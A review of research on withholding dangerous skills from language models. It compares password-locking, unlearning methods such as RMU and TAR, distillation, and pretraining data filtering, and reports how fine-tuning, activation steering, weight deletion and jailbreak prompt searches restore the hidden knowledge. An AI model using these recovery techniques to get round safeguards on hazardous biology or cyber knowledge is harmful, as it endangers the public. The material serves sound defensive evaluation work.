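Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist clever prompts, so those models were a poor test of prompting. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues strengthened the lock with *circuit breaking*, a form of training that pushes a model's internal activations on chosen prompts away from those that would produce a good answer. They then compared fine-tuning with prompting and with *activation steering*, in which a tester adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model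 runs.

In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting recovered the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, even in the circuit-broken models, but steering did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's skill. Combining techniques helped, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever a tester can use it.

Because of this difference between the tasks, a tester shouldn't treat a multiple-choice score as a measure of the whole skill. The difference also affects who can restore the skill. A lock that resists prompting could stop ordinary users of a hosted model but still fail once the weights are public.

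### A latent skill that nobody locked

Researchers lock these models deliberately, but a skill can also become latent during ordinary training. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle, which was not in the training data. To draw one, the model had to change size and colour independently. A separate classifier judged whether the picture had the requested properties.

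With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. The researchers then tried two other ways of getting the same picture at earlier points in training. They strengthened the part of the internal signal that stood for "blue" or "small", or they exaggerated the prompt, which in these models was a set of numbers, by asking for a stronger blue than the picture needed. Neither method worked before about 6,000 steps, but from then on both worked in all five runs.

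The models could therefore draw small blue circles for about 2,000 steps before they did so in response to normal requests, and in some runs they never did. Park and colleagues also took the component that interprets prompts from the end of a successful run and inserted it into earlier versions of the model. This also began to work at around 6,000 steps. Later training seems mainly to have connected the prompts to a skill the model already had.

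A further test used photographs of celebrities' faces and held back the combination of "female" and "with hat" from training. After 2 million training steps, the model had not learned to produce that combination from ordinary prompts, but changing its internal signals produced such images from around step 500,000.

Steering succeeded here although it failed on the multiple-choice questions in *The Elicitation Game*, perhaps because the concepts were simple enough for the researchers to know which signal to strengthen. Park and colleagues caution that most of their evidence comes from synthetic pictures and that real concepts are often more complicated. Their models had also seen both halves of every combination, so the experiments show that a model can assemble a withheld combination from parts it has learned, but not that it can acquire a part missing from its data. A developer who removes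 only the text that joins two permitted subjects therefore runs the risk that the model will combine them anyway.

### From hidden skills to missing ones

A password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one whose skill is hidden by accident, because the experimenters trained it on good answers to the same task before trying to restore the skill. In a post on the results, Roger and Greenblatt write that good answers are probably much less prominent in accidental cases, which would make them harder to bring out. But they also write that accidental cases could be easier, because fine-tuning may generalize further in a model that nobody has trained to do badly.

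A more important difference from withheld skills is that the training that locks a skill also exercises it, because the model must use the skill at full strength whenever a training prompt includes the password. Unlearning and filtering include no such practice, so a locked model's recovery from one demonstration is very weak evidence of how much training a filtered model would need to recover the skill.

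*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) illustrates what can happen when a model lacks more than the right habit. In its experiments, Llama 3.2 3B underwent reinforcement learning with scarce data, unreliable rewards or substitutes for a real reward. The base model failed under most of these conditions, even after fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The imperfect rewards were part of the difficulty, but the model learned well under all the conditions when fine-tuning was combined with further pretraining on text from the relevant subject, and only then.

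Locked models are still useful for studying filtered ones. When fine-tuning barely raises a filtered model's score, a tester can check whether a bad training recipe is to blame by locking the unfiltered baseline with a password and fine-tuning it the same way. If the locked baseline recovers and the filtered model doesn't, the recipe works, and the filtered model probably lacks something the baseline has.

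## Skills removed after pretraining by unlearning

Unlearning appeals to developers who have already paid to train a model. Removing the dangerous text and pretraining again would be more thorough, but it would require sorting the entire text collection and repeating the most expensive stage of training. Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy, to delete a person's data from a model on request. The ideal result is a model like one never trained on that data. To remove a dangerous skill, a developer instead collects two samples of text. The *forget set* contains examples of what the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous pathogens, and the *retain set* contains examples of what it should keep.

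### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training changes the parameters to lower the loss. *Gradient ascent* does the opposite on the forget set, so each step makes the model worse at predicting that text. Used alone, it soon damages everything else the model can do, so developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set:

total loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

Training lowers this total, which raises the loss on the forget set because that loss has a minus sign. The weight α sets how much the retain set counts. When α is zero, the method is gradient ascent alone. When both terms are used, it is called *gradient difference*.

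One problem is that the loss has no upper limit. It reaches 13.8 when the model gives the actual next token a probability of one in a million, and rises further as that probability falls. Training can therefore keep raising the loss long after the model has stopped being useful on the forget set, and making the model produce nonsense is an easy way to do it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used gradient difference to remove biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.8 to 1.3 out of 10.

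Gradient ascent also has the wrong target, because it trains the model to give the right answer almost no probability. A model that knows nothing about a four-choice question still gives the right answer a probability of one quarter. A model can only avoid the right answer reliably if it can still tell which answer is right. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, also tested *maximising entropy*, which comes closer to how an ignorant model would behave by training the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens.

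### Scrambling the model's representations

*Representation Misdirection for Unlearning*, or RMU, works on what happens inside the model. As text passes through a network, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU trains a few layers to produce meaningless activations when the text is hazardous and normal ones otherwise. Its objective has two parts:

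L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = the average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set

L_retain = the average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

Here h(x) denotes the activations that the model being trained produces for a text x at a chosen layer, and h₀(x) denotes the original model's activations for the same text and layer. The vector u is a random direction, c sets how far training pushes the activations along it, and ‖ ‖² is a squared distance.

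L_forget is small when every hazardous text produces activations near the same point, c·u. Because u is random, that point is unrelated to viruses or software, and later layers receive noise instead of information. L_retain is small when harmless text produces the same activations as before, so later layers can use them as usual. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a definite target, and training can stop once the activations reach it.

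*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the unlearning method RMU and the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the questions cover its precursors, neighbours and components. On Yi-34B, RMU lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 75.3 to 30.7 per cent, where guessing would score 25. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam, fell only from 72.6 to 70.6 per cent. A small average drop can still include large drops in particular subjects. In Zephyr-7B, a smaller model, accuracy fell sharply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which include introductory material that a developer would probably want to keep.

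Some early evidence suggested that the knowledge was gone. Li and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from a model's activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for a jailbreak prompt on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

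However, RMU had removed the knowledge from only three layers, and its developers suspected that it obscured knowledge more than it removed it. The training objective also suggests this. To scramble hazardous text and leave other text alone, the model has to recognise hazardous text, so RMU may suppress the knowledge when such text appears without erasing it. The developers also excluded fine-tuning attacks from their threat model, reasoning that a company with a closed model can apply unlearning last, just before it serves the model to users.

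### Testing on facts the attacker never saw

A model that recovers unlearned knowledge after a little fine-tuning may have retained it all along or may have relearned it from the fine-tuning examples. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that distinguishes between these explanations.

They start from a strict definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose the year had been 1949 instead, and a developer had trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the fact, the resulting parameters should not differ in any predictable way from the ones in our world. In symbols:

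I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, θ and U(θ) are the parameters before and after unlearning, and I is *mutual information*, the number of bits of information one quantity gives about another. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

They gather independent facts that the model knows, split them at random into five sets of 157, and make the model unlearn all five. Then they retrain it on four of the sets and test it on the fifth. For example, they might retrain the model on the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, then test whether it knows when Pac-Man came out.

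Knowing when a king took the throne doesn't help anyone date an arcade game, especially when the options are only a few years apart. If the retrained model gets the date of Pac-Man and most other facts in the test set right, the answers can't have come from the retraining data and must already have been in the parameters. Unlearning had suppressed all five sets of facts, and retraining on four of them can also undo the suppression of the fifth, much as unlocking one subject in a password-locked model usually unlocked the others.

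Deeb and Roger measure the result as a *recovery rate*:

recovery rate = the unlearned model's score on the test facts after retraining ÷ the original model's score on them after the same retraining

Giving the original model the same retraining matters because practice with multiple-choice questions can raise any model's score a little.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping questions removed. They compared gradient difference, RMU, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. With each method tuned so that the model lost no more than 5 per cent of its accuracy on the retain set, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent in every case.

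That figure slightly overstates the attacker's success because guessing earns points too. Suppose the original model scores 70 per cent and the retrained one 61.6, for a recovery rate of 88 per cent. If guessing alone would score 25 per cent, the retrained model has regained about 81 per cent of the original's advantage over chance. Deeb and Roger also used the test facts to choose the best result from several learning rates, which raises the measured recovery a little more. Neither effect is nearly large enough to change the conclusion that most of the information was still in the model.

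Stronger unlearning with RMU didn't stop retraining from bringing back most of the dates, even when it cut accuracy to 25 per cent on the retain set, which covers knowledge the model was meant to keep. The model therefore still held much of the information its developer wanted to remove.

The results were different for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught a model made-up birthdays for made-up people, then had it unlearn them. The recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35 per cent for the other two methods. Guessing alone gives a recovery rate of at least 25 per cent on four-choice questions, so those two methods had removed most of what the model had learned. Some of the invented people shared names in an earlier version of the experiment, which seemed to show recovery here too. Deeb and Roger fixed the data after a reviewer asked about duplicates, and the result changed.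 They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. If so, researchers who test unlearning on newly taught facts will overestimate how well it works on dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

As a control, they also ran the retraining on a model that had not previously been trained on any of the birthdays. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2 per cent, so the retraining facts revealed very little about the test facts. The pretraining facts have no such control, because every version of Llama 3 8B was pretrained on text about them. The argument there depends on the retraining facts and test facts being independent.

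A low recovery rate would not prove that the knowledge is gone, because retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest if the unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also requires facts that reveal nothing about each other, and a skill such as programming doesn't divide into pieces that independent. The test is therefore good for showing that unlearning has failed to remove knowledge, but it can't be used to establish that a model has lost a skill.

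### How little it takes to restore the skill

Deeb and Roger retrained on 628 facts from the removed subjects, but far fewer examples can be enough, and they don't have to contain anything dangerous. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested a publicly available version of Zephyr-7B that had undergone RMU, and it scored 29.9 per cent on WMDP's biosecurity questions. After fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, it scored 61.6 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for the model before unlearning. The retain set covers subjects such as general biology, so the examples were somewhat related to the test, but the set excludes hazardous material by design. Ten such examples could not have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions.

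Łucki and colleagues also trained a copy of Zephyr-7B to refuse hazardous questions. The same kind of fine-tuning brought that copy back to 57.0 per cent, so the model that had supposedly unlearned the knowledge was slightly easier to restore than the one trained only to refuse.

They recovered much of the knowledge without training on any examples. Removing certain directions from the RMU model's activations raised its score to 64.7 per cent, a little above the original model's. Deleting 0.9 per cent of its weights raised the score to 54.0 per cent, much as random noise had raised the score of a password-locked model. An improved search for jailbreak prompts reached 53.9 per cent, which overturned the early finding that such searches fail against RMU. It looked for opening text that would stop the model from recognising the subject as hazardous, which fits the idea of a switch.

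A broader comparison followed in 2025. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and tested each one against five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or activations. None of their fine-tuning attacks used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps. The table shows some of the results:

| Method | Biosecurity questions, after unlearning | Biosecurity questions, after the best tampering attack | General exam (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
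|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 70% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking | 26% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
| Tampering Attack Resistance | 28% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

Before the attacks, representation rerouting looked like the best method, scoring near chance on biosecurity with little harm elsewhere. After the attacks, its score was within 5 points of the original model's. A single training step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. RMU resisted attack somewhat better here than in the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, but the attack was limited to 16 steps, and a longer one might have closed the remaining gap.

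Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models. A developer who keeps the weights private can therefore use a short fine-tuning run as a cautious estimate of what outsiders might achieve with prompts. The estimate was less reliable for a private set of attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which fine-tuning matched or beat on 60 of the 65 models.

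The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers have proposed many unlearning methods since, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't suggest that newer methods have fixed the problem. In Glarou and Jaggi's comparison, unlearning raised a filtered model's recovery cost by only 50%. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that covers thirteen unlearning methods, observes that when a method changes the weights, the model's answers to held-out questions are treated as sufficient evidence of what it still knows. Methods that intervene only while the model runs do less harm to its general abilities, but may leave the underlying knowledge intact.

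Researchers still use RMU as a baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that a newer method gets lower WMDP scores than RMU on Llama 3 8B and Yi-34B, with slightly higher MMLU scores. That is a better trade-off for someone who uses the model as released, but it is weak evidence that the removed skills are harder to restore.

### Training against a simulated attacker

If fine-tuning undoes unlearning, a developer can try to prepare the model for it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed *Tampering Attack Resistance*, or TAR, which includes simulated attacks in the training. It looks for parameters θ that minimise:

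λ₁ × (average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over many attacks) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's parameters after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned it for several steps. L_TR is low if the attacked model still does badly on the forget domain, and L_retain is low if the unattacked model still does well outside that domain. The λs weight the two losses. Ordinary unlearning makes the current model bad at the forget domain, while TAR tries to find parameters from which fine-tuning doesn't restore the skill.

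The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximise the attacker's loss, but this only delayed the attack. The model learned to produce an enormous loss for the attacker's first few steps, after which the loss fell quickly and the attack succeeded. Training the attacked model to be uncertain, by maximising its entropy, eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulated run.

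They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, many of them not used in training, and reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps with little loss of general ability. They limited the attacker to a set number of steps, such as 500, because someone able to use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute could train a model without safeguards anyway. The method also increases the developer's training compute, since every update requires a fresh set of simulated attacks.

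Independent tests were less favourable to TAR. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, it was the only method that largely withstood short fine-tuning attacks, with a rise from 28 to 36 per cent. But the model scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation and often struggled to write fluently. They therefore considered its robustness unremarkable, since it is easy to keep a skill out of a model that can't do much. The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. When Tamirisa and colleagues restricted hazardous knowledge, they measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that a model can do well on without being able to write a good paragraph. Even on MMLU, though, Che and colleagues measured a drop of 10 points.

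The resistance also depends on the kind of attack. Deeb and Roger note that TAR's own paper shows it to be vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of the model's parameters. They applied their own test to a different defence, representation noising, which scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful material. After a wider search over training settings, the defended model recovered as well as the original did. According to Che and colleagues, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) likewise found that attackers can easily undo defences built to resist tampering. Judging by its title, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about more recent defences.

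A defence that survives a fixed list of attacks may therefore fail against a new one. This is partly because of how developers build these defences. If the knowledge is still in the parameters, an attacker needs to find only one way of recovering it that the defence doesn't block.

### Teaching a fresh model from the unlearned one

Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by discarding the old parameters. They use *distillation*, in which a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model.

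Lee and colleagues began by testing unlearning at its theoretical best. They pretrained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another of the same design on only the English. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on both Korean and English text, until the two behaved almost identically. No ordinary unlearning method could do better, because they already had the model that unlearning is meant to imitate. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster, because its parameters still held much of what it had learned about the language.

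They also trained a student from random parameters to copy the English-only model. This student behaved like the other two, but it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The training target was the same as before, so the difference in learning speed must have come from the student's starting parameters.

In practice a developer has no English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and used the result as the teacher for a new student model. The student relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher did, and in some runs almost as slowly as a model never trained on Korean.

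Training a student on an unlearned teacher's outputs can remove a skill that the teacher only hides, because the student never receives the teacher's parameters. Suppose the teacher still has Korean in its parameters but responds to Korean text by spreading its probability evenly over every token. The student learns to do the same. An even spread contains no information about Korean grammar or vocabulary, so the student can't learn them, even if the training text is full of Korean. Anyone who wants the student to have the skill then has to teach it. The developer doesn't have to sort the pretraining text, since the teacher's outputs filter out the skill. In these experiments, the labelled examples needed for unlearning came to less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

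How completely distillation removes a skill depends on how well unlearning suppresses it in the teacher. If the skill is Korean, for example, the student can learn from any Korean in the teacher's outputs. In a parallel experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. After unlearning by maximising entropy, the teacher solved 80 per cent of the retained problems and 1.3 per cent of the forbidden ones. After unlearning with RMU, it solved 62 per cent of the retained problems and 6.8 per cent of the forbidden ones, and the student trained on its outputs was less resistant to relearning than the student of the maximum-entropy teacher.

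The main drawback is the cost, since training a student from random parameters can take about as much compute as pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of starting again:

new parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × scaled random noise

They then repair the damaged model by distillation from the undamaged one. A larger α removes more of the hidden skill, but the repair takes more compute because less of the old network is left in place. At the strongest setting, the skill was as hard to restore as in a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute that retraining needed.

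Only a developer who already has the unfiltered model gets that saving. A developer starting from nothing would need one pretraining run with filtering, or a full run plus another 60 to 80 per cent with this method. The comparison also counts training steps, and each distillation step involves running the teacher as well as training the student, so the real saving is probably smaller. But many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. For them, unlearning before a planned distillation would add very little compute.

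The results were weaker on the hazardous-knowledge questions. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Google's pretrained Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. The method slowed relearning in biosecurity and cybersecurity, but the model lost nearly 5 per cent on MMLU, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining data. A developer with more compute could repair the model for longer, but the only results that match retraining on filtered data come from small models built for the experiment.

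## Skills left out by filtering the pretraining data

Unlearning is applied after the knowledge is already in the model's parameters. Filtering the pretraining data keeps the knowledge out, but the developer first has to find the text that teaches the unwanted skill among hundreds of millions of documents. That is too many for people to read, so a classifier sorts them, and its mistakes affect what the model learns.

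### Filtering whole documents

The classifier scores each document by how likely it is to belong to the forget domain, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

A classifier can miss a document from the forget domain (a *false negative*), which the model may then learn from, or remove a harmless document (a *false positive*) containing something the model was supposed to learn. Lowering the threshold for removal reduces false negatives but adds false positives. Researchers summarise the balance with *recall*, the share of forget-domain documents that the filter catches, and *precision*, the share of removed documents that belonged to the forget domain.

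High precision is difficult when the subject is rare. Suppose 10,000 documents in a million concern the forget domain, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of everything else. It removes 9,500 documents from the forget domain and 49,500 harmless ones, so only 16 per cent of what it removes belongs to that domain. The other 500 documents from the domain stay in the training data.

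O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered biology related to weapons out of the pretraining data in two stages to save compute. They had a language model pick out technical terms from papers on the subject, then kept any document with fewer than two of those terms. This text search cleared about 92 per cent of the documents, and a classifier assessed the rest. The whole procedure used less than 1 per cent as much compute as training the model.

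The filtering favoured false positives over false negatives. In the standard two-stage version, the classifier removed any document it gave at least a 1 per cent chance of belonging to the forget domain. With a 50 per cent threshold, the filter removed only 0.9 per cent of the pretraining documents. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document containing two listed terms, or 8.4 per cent of the total.

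Nearly all the expert-chosen examples that O'Brien and colleagues had for training a classifier were scientific papers. A classifier trained on these alone might have missed the same information in a lecture, so they had a language model rewrite the papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had no labelled documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they generated some with a language model. They scored classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of what to flag, did best on the generated documents with 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the job scored 0.94. But a two-step filter that used both produced a model slightly better at weapons questions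 than one trained on unfiltered data, although filtering with the small classifier alone worked. The researchers suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the generated ones. A good classifier score is therefore weak evidence that a filter works until someone has trained a model on the filtered text.

### Filtering single tokens

A document often mixes subjects. When Rathi and Radford sorted a collection of educational web pages, their document classifier marked 18 per cent of the pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. About 77 per cent of all pages contained at least one medical token. Removing whole documents therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and left some medical text in many of the remaining pages.

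*Token filtering* targets small pieces of unwanted text within a document. In a news story about an injured footballer, it would filter out the diagnosis and keep the match report. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. With *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them, because training ignores its loss on them. *Token removal* also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never reads it. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical words by using them to predict the words that follow.

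Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into features that people can describe in words. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs, to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Running the autoencoder over all the pretraining text would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a small classifier, which reads the text on both sides of a token, to imitate the labels. The classifier's F1 score was 0.89 on web pages.

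In models with 521 million parameters, the researchers varied the threshold so that the filters removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently left the model better at biology than document filtering did. They also flipped some of the classifier's labels at random to test the effect of errors. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when the classifier was accurate, but further errors mattered less once it was poor.

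A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and training a larger model. The filter then removes nearly all of the forget domain along with much of the retain domain, and a large model can learn the retain domain from what is left, though it loses some general ability. Filtering is less effective when it starts late. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40 per cent of training unfiltered, the filter became about ten times less effective, as measured by compute slowdown.

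### What the filtered models lost

Chen and colleagues report that filtering reduced performance on questions about weapons by 33 per cent. The figure is relative to the model's margin over guessing, not to its accuracy. The questions had four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The unfiltered model scored 33.7 and the filtered one 30.8:

share of the margin that remained = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

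Accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, or about 9 per cent of its original value, but that was a third of its margin over chance. If the models knew some answers and guessed the rest, the unfiltered model knew only about 12 per cent of the answers and the filtered model about 8 per cent. Each accuracy has an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the 33 per cent fall in the margin is uncertain by 5 or 6 points either way. Chen and colleagues also chose this threshold from several after seeing the results, which tends to make a method look better than it is. They found no significant loss at that threshold in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code or prose.

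O'Brien and colleagues trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They stopped when the unfiltered baseline reached 50 per cent on the biology questions in WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test that many unlearning studies use. That score overstates the model's knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent. They therefore discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a separate test of 1,076 questions, they gave the model no list of options. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable as its choice.

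| Filter | Options shown | Options not shown | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list alone, with a classifier added for the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

By Chen and colleagues' formula, these filters removed 42 to 50 per cent of the margin over guessing when the model was shown the answer options, and 84 to 100 per cent when it was not. One explanation is that the filtered models had lost most of the facts but could still rule out implausible options. The general scores moved slightly in both directions, with no visible damage from filtering.

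Rathi and Radford's largest models scored near chance on medical exams, and their written answers were also poor. After training the models to chat, Rathi and Radford asked them commonly searched health questions and had another language model judge the replies. Token filtering made the replies at least 10 times less correct. One model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The model trained with document filtering correctly connected it with food but named the wrong microbes.

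The same approach works on models that don't process ordinary language. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which scientists write as strings of letters, and a *protein language model* learns to predict hidden letters in those strings. Biologists use these models to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins.

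Removing all viral proteins took out 0.9 per cent of the sequences. The loss on viral proteins rose by 0.006 in the smallest model but by 0.17 in the largest, which means the probability the largest model gave to the right amino acid fell by about 16 per cent on average. Removing similar non-viral proteins as well, for a total of 4.8 per cent of the sequences, brought the rise in loss to about 0.26. The loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size.

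Maiwald and colleagues also compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory results, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. Filtering out viral proteins lowered the correlation for those proteins by 0.12 in the largest model and 0.07 in the next largest, with no clear effect in smaller models. Increasing model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the filtered models' correlation on viral proteins only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered models', but 99 per cent as much on non-viral proteins. Filtering mainly kept the larger models from acquiring a skill that the small models lacked.

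One family of viruses accounted for more than three quarters of the increase in loss in the largest model. In the models with 650 million parameters, removing viral families from the training data harmed predictions about those families but had little effect on predictions about other viruses. Knowledge of one family therefore didn't transfer well to another, which is useful to someone who wants to withhold a narrow subject. The narrowest filter removed 0.1 per cent of the sequences and raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.10 in these models, while a filter that removed about 42 times as many sequences raised it by 0.16.

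Developers already use such filters in biology. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and others). The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of its open version. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this made ESM3 substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly changed its predictions for other proteins. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's withheld abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes, but nobody can tell how much of the loss they reversed because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

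### What filtering does to a model's behaviour

Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing habits. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that filtered toxic text out of the pretraining data. In both, the filtered models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a fact comes from a few documents that a filter can find, whereas rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge. A model can also need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

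A model trained without data on a dangerous subject might not recognise questions about it, and so might answer them with confident nonsense instead of refusing. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

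The researchers think the token-filtered model only had to learn to separate words it had trained on from words it hadn't, which is easier than recognising toxicity in familiar words. Small filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, which fits this explanation. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole withheld subject more easily than to refuse some parts and discuss others.

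### Fine-tuning a filtered model

Fine-tuning a model on unrelated text is a useful first test of whether a skill is hidden or missing, because the text can uncover a skill but can't teach it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on encyclopedia articles. One was an unfiltered model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal response to chosen subjects. The fine-tuning quickly restored that knowledge. The filtered models did no better on the biology questions than before, which is good evidence that filtering had done more than make them less likely to answer.

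They then fine-tuned the models on papers from the forget domain for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, using more steps and distinct examples than any earlier attack they compared. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by existing defences applied after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as resistant up to that limit, while Maiwald and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that a run of up to 10,000 steps would restore the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues put the compute cost of one such run at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't a large amount of fine-tuning in absolute terms, but they expect good training data to be harder to obtain than compute.

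O'Brien and colleagues also tested filtering against a *latent-space attack*, which changes a model's internal activations while it processes a prompt but leaves its parameters alone. They searched for changes that made the model answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied the same changes to other questions. Circuit breaking combined with training against such attacks held up better than filtering when the prompt included the answer options, but filtering held up better when it didn't. The sample questions were too few to teach much biology, and they suspect that the attack found general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack. The test doesn't show what happens when someone puts the missing text in the prompt.

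In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data and also added false documents about the forget domain, hoping the model would learn the wrong facts. The false documents made the filtered models slightly slower to relearn the subject, but often raised the models' scores before any attack, which may have been because they familiarised the models with biology well enough to help them guess. Developers therefore can't count on misinformation to improve on filtering.

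Rathi and Radford compared filtering directly with unlearning. They applied RMU, which scrambles a model's representations of the forget domain, to the unfiltered baselines, then fine-tuned all the models on medical articles until their loss matched the original baseline's. In the largest models, the results relative to RMU were:

| How Rathi and Radford withheld medicine | Fine-tuning tokens needed, compared with RMU |
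|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as many |
| Token filtering with loss masking | 3 times as many |
| Token removal | 13 times as many |

Before fine-tuning, RMU looked the strongest, with a loss on medical text about three times that of token removal, but most of that gap disappeared within a few steps. The filtered models improved gradually, as one would expect of models learning something new.

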